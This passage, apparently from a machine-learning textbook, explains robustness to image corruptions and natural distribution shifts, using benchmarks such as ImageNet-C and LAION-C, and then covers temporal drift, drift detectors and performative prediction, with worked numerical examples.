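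A distortion acts on a finished input. Under an operation *c*, such as blurring, the model receives *c(x)* instead of *x*, while the correct label stays the same. Blur removes fine detail, so a network that learned to recognise cats partly by their fur loses that evidence. Noise adds fine texture that the training images lacked. Natural variation arises earlier, in the scene itself or in how someone depicted or described it. Every patch of the picture may look ordinary, but the combination is rare. A network trained mostly on upright chairs beside tables may depend on the vertical legs or the table.

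Heavy distortion can destroy so much information that no classifier, human or machine, could recover the label. Natural variation rarely does that. A person recognises the overturned chair at once, so nearly all of the lost accuracy is due to the model. Some inputs combine variation and distortion. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of a traffic sign in a snowstorm, where the scene is unfamiliar and the sign is partly hidden. Testers can imitate the snow by turning part of a clear image white. They can do this with any labelled image, but testing natural variation usually requires new photographs and labels, so tests of distortion came first and are more common.

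### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its standard version has 1,000 classes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruption algorithms to the images researchers normally use to test classifiers. Three add noise, four add blur, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four make digital changes (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five levels of severity, which gives 75 versions of every image. Where possible, the effect also varies at random, so that no two images get the same fog. Researchers are not supposed to train on these 15 corruptions, but they can use four others, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens, for tuning.

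Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of a common reference, the 2012 network AlexNet. Write *E<sub>s,c</sub>* for the error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error of a classifier *f* is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions. A second measure counts only the errors that corruption adds to those on clean images:

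$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

Here is an invented case with two corruptions instead of 15. All figures are error rates in per cent.

| Corruption | Classifier | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
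| Noise | New model | 20 | 28 | 40 | 56 | 70 | 86 | 280 |
| Noise | AlexNet | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| Fog | New model | 20 | 26 | 32 | 40 | 50 | 62 | 210 |
| Fog | AlexNet | 40 | 46 | 52 | 60 | 66 | 76 | 300 |

The corruption error is 280/350, or 80%, for noise and 210/300, or 70%, for fog, so the mCE is 75%. The relative version subtracts five times each model's clean error from its sum, which gives 180/150, or 120%, for noise and 110/100, or 110%, for fog, an average of 115%. The new model makes fewer errors than AlexNet at every severity, but its accuracy drops more from its level on clean inputs.

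Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real networks. ResNet-50, a widely used design, had a clean error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, and an mCE of 76.7%. Its relative mCE, however, was 105%. They concluded that progress on corrupted images came mostly from progress on clean ones. The relative measure penalizes accurate models, since they have more accuracy to lose when a corruption destroys most of the information. Some larger networks still improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

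Both measures are averages, so a model can score well and still fail on one particular corruption. They also leave out the worst-case changes that an attacker would look for.

### Training on altered images

The main remedy for distortion is data augmentation. Each time the training procedure draws an image, it applies a random alteration *t* from a chosen collection *T* and keeps the label. Training then minimises

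$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\ell(f(t(x_i)),\,y_i)\big]$$

Augmentation in effect widens the training distribution P to include altered inputs, and it helps to the extent that *T* resembles what the model will encounter in use. One well-known method repaints training photographs in the styles of other pictures, which makes texture a less reliable guide to the label. Training ResNet-50 on both ordinary and repainted images lowered its mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%.

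The gains often do not extend to corruptions outside *T*. Hendrycks and Dietterich summarise several earlier experiments on this. Geirhos and colleagues found that further training on specific corruptions did not generalise to others. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich found that training on one type of blur was not enough to handle other types, and that training on several blurs at once could slightly lower performance.

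Banning training on the test corruptions does not fully protect a benchmark, because an augmentation can resemble those corruptions without copying them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, who found that augmentations proposed for general robustness had worked well on ImageNet-C only because they were similar to its corruptions.

### LAION-C and models trained on the web

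Models trained on web images have often been trained on noise, blur and compression that nobody added deliberately. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web images, and easily found pictures with defects like those in ImageNet-C. A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because its training data included the test distortions, in which case the score is not evidence that it can handle new ones.

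Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions too artificial to be common online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures. The others cover it with stickers or geometric shapes, break it into bent vertical lines, shift strips of it sideways as in a digital glitch, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard. The task is to choose among 16 broad classes, such as dog or bottle. LAION-C is about 70 units from LAION by a standard measure of distance between sets of images, while ImageNet-C is about 40 units from it.

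Li and colleagues also take the lower scores on LAION-C as a sign that it is further from the training data. On its own that would be weak evidence, since a distortion can be hard merely because it hides the object, and they had set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard network would do no better than chance. They therefore checked how much information the distorted images still held. They took a large vision transformer already trained on LAION and trained it further on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions:

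| Distortion | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitch | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| None | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Most of the original errors were therefore avoidable. The table also shows how much augmentation can achieve on a known distortion, but it has no results for distortions outside the six. Li and colleagues suspect the retrained network succeeded by using cues that people would not use.

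The LAION-C study compared 58 models with 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best models roughly matched the best person on the mosaic, glitch and vertical-line images, and did far better than the best person on the other three kinds. People still beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been well ahead on distorted images. The comparison slightly overstates the performance of both groups, because it picks the best model and the best person separately for each distortion. Models and people also tended to fail on different images. Their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 means identical mistakes. LAION-C was also hard for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced.

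### New photographs of familiar things

In the classic test of natural variation, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to repeat the process used to build ImageNet. They collected 10,000 new photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the original source, and online workers checked the labels in a copy of the original task. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten classes.

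Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the relationship well:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}} - 20.2\%$$

The slope of 1.11 means that the latest models gained slightly more on the new test set than on the old one. If years of competition had merely fitted models to the old test set, they should have gained less on the new one.

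Recht and colleagues traced the drop to selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image showed the named class. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average on new images chosen to match the selection frequencies of the original ones, but rose by 2.1 points on the images with the highest frequencies. The researchers had reviewed both sets by hand to remove wrong labels.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching itself was flawed. About ten workers had judged each image, so the frequencies were noisy. Suppose eight of ten workers accept an image from ImageNet and eight of ten accept a new candidate from Flickr. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out unclear images, but the Flickr pool still held many, so the candidate's frequency is more likely to be too high by chance. Matching on these frequencies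 therefore makes the new test set harder. When 40 workers judged each image afresh, the average frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained, with a margin of 1.5.

The models still misclassified those photographs, so the loss of accuracy was real. But about 70% of the loss came from images that people also find harder to match to the label, and much less of it is evidence of a weakness specific to machines.

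### Accuracy on the line

The straight line appeared in many other places. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, each on data from its training distribution and on shifted data. They rescaled both accuracies with the probit function Φ<sup>−1</sup>, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The relationship was then close to

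$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P) + v$$

with constants *u* and *v* that depend on the pair of datasets. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between the old and new ImageNet test sets, and for 98.4% on satellite images from later years. In their detailed tests, changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

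Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give each classifier a skill *s* and each image a difficulty *τ*, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(*s* − *τ*). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the accuracy works out as

$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

On the probit scale, accuracy on any test set is then a linear function of skill, so the accuracies on two test sets are linear functions of each other. If a new set has the same spread of difficulty but harder images, *u* = 1 and *v* is negative. With *v* = −0.5, for example, a classifier with 80% accuracy on the old set gets 63% on the new one, and a classifier with 90% gets 78%. The gap between them grows from 10 points to 15, which fits the pattern of slopes above 1.

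The explanation assumes that the same skill works on both test sets, which is not always true. Miller and colleagues report that among models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, or chance, to 95%. The linear relationship also broke down under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images and under Y|X shifts in the tabular data of the previous section. Even when a line fits the data well overall, subsets of the data can follow different trends. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the slope, so that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution have lower accuracy on the shifted one.

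### Effective robustness

Where the line does hold, any method that raises ordinary accuracy will also raise accuracy under the shift. To credit a method with robustness, researchers need to know whether it does better than the line predicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

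where acc<sub>1</sub> is accuracy on the standard test set, acc<sub>2</sub> is accuracy on the shifted one, and *β(x)* is the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is *x*. They estimate *β* by fitting a line to models trained without any robustness method. A second quantity, relative robustness, compares a modified model *f′* with the same model before the change:

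$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose an ordinary model scores 80% on the old ImageNet test set and 68.6% on the new one, exactly as the line from Recht and colleagues predicts (1.11 × 80 − 20.2). A change to its training then lowers these scores to 70% and 62%. The line predicts 57.5% on the new set for a model that scores 70% on the old one, so the modified model's effective robustness is +4.5 points. Its relative robustness is −6.6 points, because it scores that much lower on the new set than the original model did. The original model is therefore still better for classifying the new photographs, and a useful method needs positive values of both measures.

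### From synthetic corruptions to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They list 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness method such as special data augmentation, and 30 trained on much more data, but do not account for the other ten. The synthetic tests consisted of 38 corruptions, a change of artistic style and several adversarial attacks. The natural tests used unmodified images from seven datasets, including the new ImageNet test set and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied positions and settings.

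Robustness to synthetic changes carried over poorly to natural shifts. Among the nonstandard models, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on the new ImageNet test set was 0.24, so differences in one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation for adversarial attacks was −0.05. The other natural datasets led to similar conclusions. No single corruption consistently predicted robustness to natural shifts. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur correlated better than most with robustness to some natural shifts, but models trained on brightness changes or blur gained no substantial effective robustness to those shifts.

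Two tests counted an answer as correct only if the model was right on every one of several neighbouring video frames. On one of these tests, models trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They were more consistent from frame to frame but less accurate than the models they came from.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it did not always help. On the new ImageNet test set, effective robustness was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 classes, 1.5 for one trained on a billion Instagram images, and −0.2 for one trained on 300 million images. In the best case, extra data narrowed the drop in accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. When Taori and colleagues trained on smaller random samples of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective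 robustness did not change, so quantity alone is unlikely to explain the gains. Overlap between training and test images may explain some of them. Li and colleagues cite evidence that test sets built from paintings, sketches and other styles overlap with LAION.

The main exception to this poor transfer is ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, on which a combination of two augmentation methods gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. This is plausibly because both the augmentations and painting alter texture. These 2020 results cover ImageNet models of that period. They show that a high corruption score is poor evidence of robustness to new photographs, though augmentation can improve robustness to a natural shift that resembles it.

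Synthetic corruptions can still help predict which images a model will misclassify when they are photographed again from a screen or a print. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 44 classifiers. For each classifier, they ranked the images it classified correctly by the average probability it gave the right class under synthetic corruption. Under mild recapture conditions, the 20% of images with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures from screens and 45% of those from prints. The 20% with the lowest confidence on the clean image contained 58% and 36%, and a random 20% would contain 20% on average. Testers who can rephotograph only some of their images can therefore use synthetic corruptions to choose which ones. The ranking compares images for one model, so it does not show which model to choose.

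### Underspecification

Two models with the same design, training data and test accuracy can respond differently to a shift. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. Engineers can't distinguish these models by their held-out scores, so which one they get depends on arbitrary details of training.

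Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the rate of transmission per day and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. If the data show a growth rate of 0.2, the values *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10 fit, and so do *β* = 0.7 and *D* = 2. In the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5% with the second. Early case data cannot show which pair is correct, no matter how much is collected, but a medical study of how long patients stay infectious would.

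A neural network has millions of parameters, so it has far more room for such ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the initial parameters. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and repeated its final training on ImageNet 30 times with different random elements. They tested both groups on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-C at its highest severity. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

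| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between training runs of ResNet-50 was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on clean ones, and a run's accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. More data and a larger network raised every average but did not remove the spread. A published difference of a point or two on a single corruption may therefore be due to the choice of random seed, unless the researchers trained each model several times.

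These results are compatible with accuracy on the line. The line describes models whose accuracies differ by tens of points, whereas clean accuracy differed by about a tenth of a point between seeds. The variation between seeds was also small on ObjectNet, a natural shift, and large mainly on certain corruptions.

D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random starting point of the final stage of training. The versions' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the versions gave about equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. The new-camera test had only 287 images, but chance alone was unlikely to explain the larger spread. A hospital with a new camera could choose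 among such versions by testing them on its own labelled images, but the original test set would not help.

### Sensitivity to rewording

For a language model, a paraphrase is natural variation and a typing error is distortion. In both cases a tester can compare the answers to matched inputs. The tester writes several versions of each question that should have the same answer, puts them all to the model and counts how often the answer changes. The usual comparison of average accuracies can miss such changes. Wei and colleagues express the fall in accuracy between two versions of a test as

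$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{changed}} = h - r$$

where *h* is the share of items on which a right answer becomes wrong, and *r* is the share on which a wrong answer becomes right. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly in each of two wordings, *h* and *r* could both be zero or both be 20%. In the second case, rewording decides whether the model is right on 40% of the questions, although its accuracy has not moved.

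Hendrycks and Dietterich applied the same idea to images. They made short sequences in which a picture gradually changed and counted how often the predicted class differed between neighbouring frames. When the picture's scale changed, ResNet-18's prediction differed 15.6% of the time. For language, D'Amour and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which systems gave unstable answers after typing errors or seemingly irrelevant word substitutions.

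Current models remain sensitive to damaged text. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that accept text, images and sound together. They used 273 questions and 14 kinds of damage, each at four severities, and kept the correct answer to each question fixed. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the models at the highest severity.

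| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Typing errors | Dropped words | Shuffled words | Visual noise | Low resolution | Muted sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | −4.3 | −11.6 | −8.6 | −10.6 | +0.9 | −3.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.4 | −5.9 | −11.4 | −9.9 | −15.6 | +0.6 | −7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6 | −4.0 | −9.5 | −8.4 | −3.3 | −1.8 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.4 | −8.5 | −11.6 | −14.6 | −9.6 | −1.2 | −7.1 |

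Model rankings changed when the inputs were degraded. Gemini 3.5 Flash led Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus by about five points on clean inputs but trailed it by nearly eight under visual noise. With 273 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly five points, so smaller differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

The losses on text are also harder to interpret than those on images and sound. Annotators discarded about a fifth of the damaged images and recordings, which people could not make sense of, but they did not check the damaged texts individually. So some of the harm from dropped words may come from missing information that no reader could recover. None of the four kinds of text damage is a paraphrase, so the modest loss from typing errors does not measure how stable the answers would be if someone reworded the question.

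Under heavy visual noise, all 14 models tested by Kang and colleagues scored lower with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. This may be because a mildly damaged sentence still influences the answer but gets a detail wrong, while a heavily damaged one has little influence. The experiment does not establish the cause.

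## Drift over time

A trained model's parameters stay fixed while the people, machines and diseases that shape its data keep changing. A single deployment distribution Q cannot describe this change, so we write P<sub>t</sub> for the joint distribution of inputs and labels at time *t*. The expected loss of a fixed model then depends on *t*.

Drift occurs between times *t* and *u* if P<sub>t</sub> ≠ P<sub>u</sub>. A single odd input is not drift, because an unchanged distribution also produces rare cases.

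### Forms of drift

Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, classify drift by how the distribution changes over time. In the table, A and B stand for the old and new distributions.

| Form | How P<sub>t</sub> moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A before some date, B after it | A chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. |
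| Gradual | A mixture (1 − w<sub>t</sub>)A + w<sub>t</sub>B, with w<sub>t</sub> rising from 0 to 1 | A reader of property news moves from houses to holiday homes, but keeps going back to houses for a while. |
| Incremental | Through many intermediate distributions | A sensor wears out and loses accuracy little by little. |
| Recurring | Back to A after a time away | An old fashion returns. |

The form of drift determines how useful old data are. After a sudden drift, examples from before the change can make a new model less accurate, but if the drift is recurring, they will become useful again. Real drift often mixes several forms.

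To measure how far a distribution has moved, Webb, Lee and colleagues, in *Analyzing concept drift and shift from sample data*, use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

$$\sigma_{t,u} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{z}\,|P_t(z) - P_u(z)|$$

If three kinds of case make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data in one month and 30%, 30% and 40% in the next, the distance between the two months is 0.2. Webb and colleagues measured this distance in data from the Australian electricity market, comparing the 30 days before each date with the 30 days after it. The distance jumped on 2 May 1997, when a trial of interstate trading began and the price in Victoria, until then constant in the data, started to vary. The share of periods with rising prices changed much less. Computing the distance separately for each variable shows which ones changed. A single distance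 for all the variables together is less informative, because adding variables can never lower it, and with many variables small differences push it towards 1.

### What "data drift" and "concept drift" mean

Drift can change the correct label for an input, or only which inputs arrive. For example, a model might predict which articles on a property site will interest a reader. If the site hires an editor with a new style, the articles look different but the reader's interests stay the same. If the reader buys a house and starts planning holidays, the correct label for the same article changes.

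Authors name these changes inconsistently. In their survey, Gama and colleagues call a change in P(Y|X) "real concept drift" and a change in P(X) "virtual drift", and they list several conflicting definitions of the second term. Webb and colleagues define a concept as the whole joint distribution, so any drift is concept drift. *Concept Drift Detection Through Resampling* uses the term for a change in a model's prediction loss, so whether drift has occurred depends on the model as well as the data. "Data drift" usually refers to the inputs, though some practitioners use it for any change. Here, data drift means covariate shift over time, and concept drift means Y|X shift over time.

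### The Drift Detection Method

If correct labels arrive soon after each prediction, a monitor can simply watch the error rate. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), turned this idea into the Drift Detection Method. After *i* cases with an error rate of *p<sub>i</sub>*, the standard deviation of that rate is

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

The method updates both numbers after every case and remembers the values *p*<sub>min</sub> and *s*<sub>min</sub> at which their sum was lowest. It then applies two thresholds:

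$$\text{warning: } p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min} \qquad\qquad \text{alarm: } p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$$

The method starts storing examples when the error rate reaches the warning level. If the error rate then reaches the alarm level, the method discards the model and trains a new one on the stored examples. If the error rate falls back first, the method treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

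Suppose a model makes 100 errors in its first 1,000 cases, and *p<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>i</sub>* is then at its lowest so far. The standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, so the warning comes when *p<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>i</sub>* reaches 11.9% and the alarm when it reaches 12.8%. The concept then changes, and the model gets 30% of new cases wrong. After about 50 of them, the overall error rate is 10.9% and the sum crosses the warning threshold. After about 104, the rate is 11.9% and the sum crosses the alarm threshold. The replacement model is trained on the cases between the warning and the alarm, so it starts with only about 55 examples.

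A long record of good performance makes the method slower to detect a change. After 10,000 cases at a 10% error rate, the same change takes about 308 cases to trigger the alarm, because the new errors are a smaller share of the total. The thresholds are closer to 10%, but not by enough to compensate.

The 2004 experiments used eight artificial datasets, with 1,000 examples between changes. On one with sudden changes, a neural network's final error was 35.1% without the detector and 0.2% with it. On the one with gradual drift, the detector reduced the network's error only from 23.3% to 22.5%, but it reduced a decision tree's error from 20.5% to 10.9%. A perceptron, a simple linear model, gained little on most of the datasets. The detector raised no alarm on census data from a single point in time, which should contain no drift.

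The researchers also predicted price movements in the Australian electricity data. For the last day, a decision tree trained on all earlier data had an error rate of 18.7%, one trained on the last year had 12.5%, and one trained on the examples chosen by the detector had 10.4%. A day contains only 48 half-hour cases, so these rates correspond to nine, six and five errors. The test on the last week is firmer evidence because it has 336 cases. The error rates there were 23.5%, 24.7% and 19.9%, in the same order.

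### Late labels, missing labels and monitors of inputs

Labels often arrive late. A bank waits months or years to learn whether a borrower will repay. If every label in the worked example arrived 500 cases late, the alarm would sound after about 604 new cases instead of 104, and the model would make about 100 extra errors in the meantime. If labels arrived on time but for only one case in ten, the alarm would sound after about 1,040 new cases.

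Missing labels can also hide an entire type of error, as when a lender's measured error rate leaves out good borrowers whom the model wrongly turned down. Even when every label is available, average accuracy can hide a large drop for a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% accurate at another. The two-point difference could come entirely from a 20-point drop for a tenth of the patients.

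Monitors that track only inputs can react to data drift at once, but they can't show whether it harms the model's performance. For example, a new camera can trigger an alarm even if the model's predictions on its images are all correct. These monitors also miss any concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, a detector for tabular foundation models that is intended to reduce such false alarms. These models are networks trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. They predict new rows from a table of labelled examples supplied as context, without changing their parameters. CALD briefly retrains the final part of the network to classify a small set of labelled familiar examples correctly and to predict differently from the original network on a new unlabelled batch. If the batch resembles the familiar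 examples, these two goals conflict and the loss on the familiar examples stays high. If the batch differs from them, the network can meet both goals and the loss falls. CALD repeats the procedure on *K* batches of familiar data and raises an alarm if the loss for the new batch is below the α-quantile of those losses.

If CALD's settings are fixed in advance, the chance of a false alarm on a batch from the familiar distribution is at most α + 1/(*K* + 1), or 6% for α = 5% and *K* = 99. On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and raised fewer alarms on harmless ones. However, the researchers chose one of its settings using data known to be shifted, so the false-alarm bound does not cover their main results. Their proof that harmful shifts lower the loss applies only to extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it. CALD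 uses no labels from the new batch, so it too cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

### How much accuracy models lose with age

A system that estimated flu cases from internet searches performed very well in 2008 but predicted double the true incidence in 2013. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) cite this case in *Wild-Time* and test drift more systematically. They trained models on the earlier years of five datasets, then compared performance on held-out examples from those years with performance on examples from later years. The figures are accuracies in per cent, except those for predicting death in hospital, which are AUROC values multiplied by 100.

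| Task | Training period | Later years | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| News category from a headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Research field from a paper's title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

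The average drop is about 11.5 points, or about 14.5% relative to the starting values, so the 20% given in the abstract is too high by either measure. The researchers selected datasets that showed substantial drops, so the table shows how large the drops can be, not how common they are. Accuracy does not always fall steadily, either. Models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

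None of the 12 alternatives consistently outperformed ordinary training. Fine-tuning the model on each period in turn, which favours recent data, raised accuracy on later research papers from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered it on later satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, examined model age more directly. They tested four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waits, flight delays and share prices, leaving out datasets with abrupt changes. For each of the 128 model-dataset pairs, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, tested it a random number of days later, and divided its mean squared error by its error at the time of training.

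They report degradation in 91% of the pairs but give no threshold for what counted, so it is hard to tell from the figure how much the models degraded. Relative error can also make a small loss look large. If a model explains 90% of the variation in an outcome, doubling its error raises the unexplained share from 10% to 20%, so it still explains 80%. The same doubling takes a model that starts at 70% down to 40%.

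On the same weather data, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model stayed accurate. The expected loss of a fixed model cannot change if P<sub>t</sub> does not, so Vela and colleagues go too far when they conclude that ageing is separate from drift. Their results do show that the size of the drift is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose, because models differ in how much they depend on whatever has changed.

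Drift also affects language models. *Wild-Time* used DistilBERT, a small language model, for its news and research-paper tasks, and Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models became steadily worse at predicting text written after their training data. In *Dyport*, a benchmark of systems that propose biomedical hypotheses, the performance of every system trained on data up to 2015 declined gradually from 2016 to 2022.

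Many tests hide this kind of loss because they mix old and new examples at random. *TabReD* (2024) found 53 commonly used tabular datasets that may contain drift, but only 15 have the timestamps needed to test a model on later data. Its own benchmark of industrial data always tests models on data from a later period than the training data.

### Drift caused by the model

A model's predictions can change the data it later receives. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, give the example of fraudsters who adapt to the models that detect them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named the general phenomenon performative prediction. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining on the latest data then produces a sequence of models:

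$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_k)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

where *Z* is an example, its input and label together. The sequence settles if it reaches a stable point, a model that is already the best one for the data it causes.

A hypothetical navigation service publishes a single forecast θ of the rush-hour journey time on a motorway. Forecasting a longer journey keeps more drivers away, so the true average is 45 − 0.5θ minutes. The service starts with a forecast of 40 minutes and replaces each forecast with the average it has just observed. Its next forecasts are 25, 32.5, 28.75 and 30.6, and they approach a stable point of 30, where forecast and outcome agree. If drivers react three times as strongly and the average is 75 − 1.5θ, the stable point is still 30, but the forecasts don't converge to it. Starting from 32, they go to 27, 34.5, 23.25 and 40.1, moving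 further from 30 each time.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles under three conditions. The distribution must respond in moderation, so that changing the parameters by some amount moves D(θ) by at most ε times that amount. (They measure movement by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance one would have to shift the examples.) The loss must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most β as the data or parameters change. It must also be strongly convex, so that it curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least γ and has a single clear minimum. If

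$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

then each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the forecast, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1. The distance halves each round when ε is 0.5, and grows by half when ε is 1.5.

In their simulation of credit scoring, retraining also settled when applicants responded weakly, but not when they responded strongly. The theorem doesn't cover most neural networks, because their loss is not strongly convex in their parameters, though retraining them may still settle.

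A stable model is not always the best one available, as strategic classification shows. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) studied it as a game in which a decision-maker publishes a rule and people then spend money or effort changing their features to get a better decision. Suppose that loan applicants repay if their original credit score is at least 600 and default otherwise. Each can raise their score by up to 50 points in ways that don't affect repayment, and every score has the same number of applicants. If the lender approves everyone with 600 or more, applicants who started between 550 and 599 raise their scores to 600, get loans and default.

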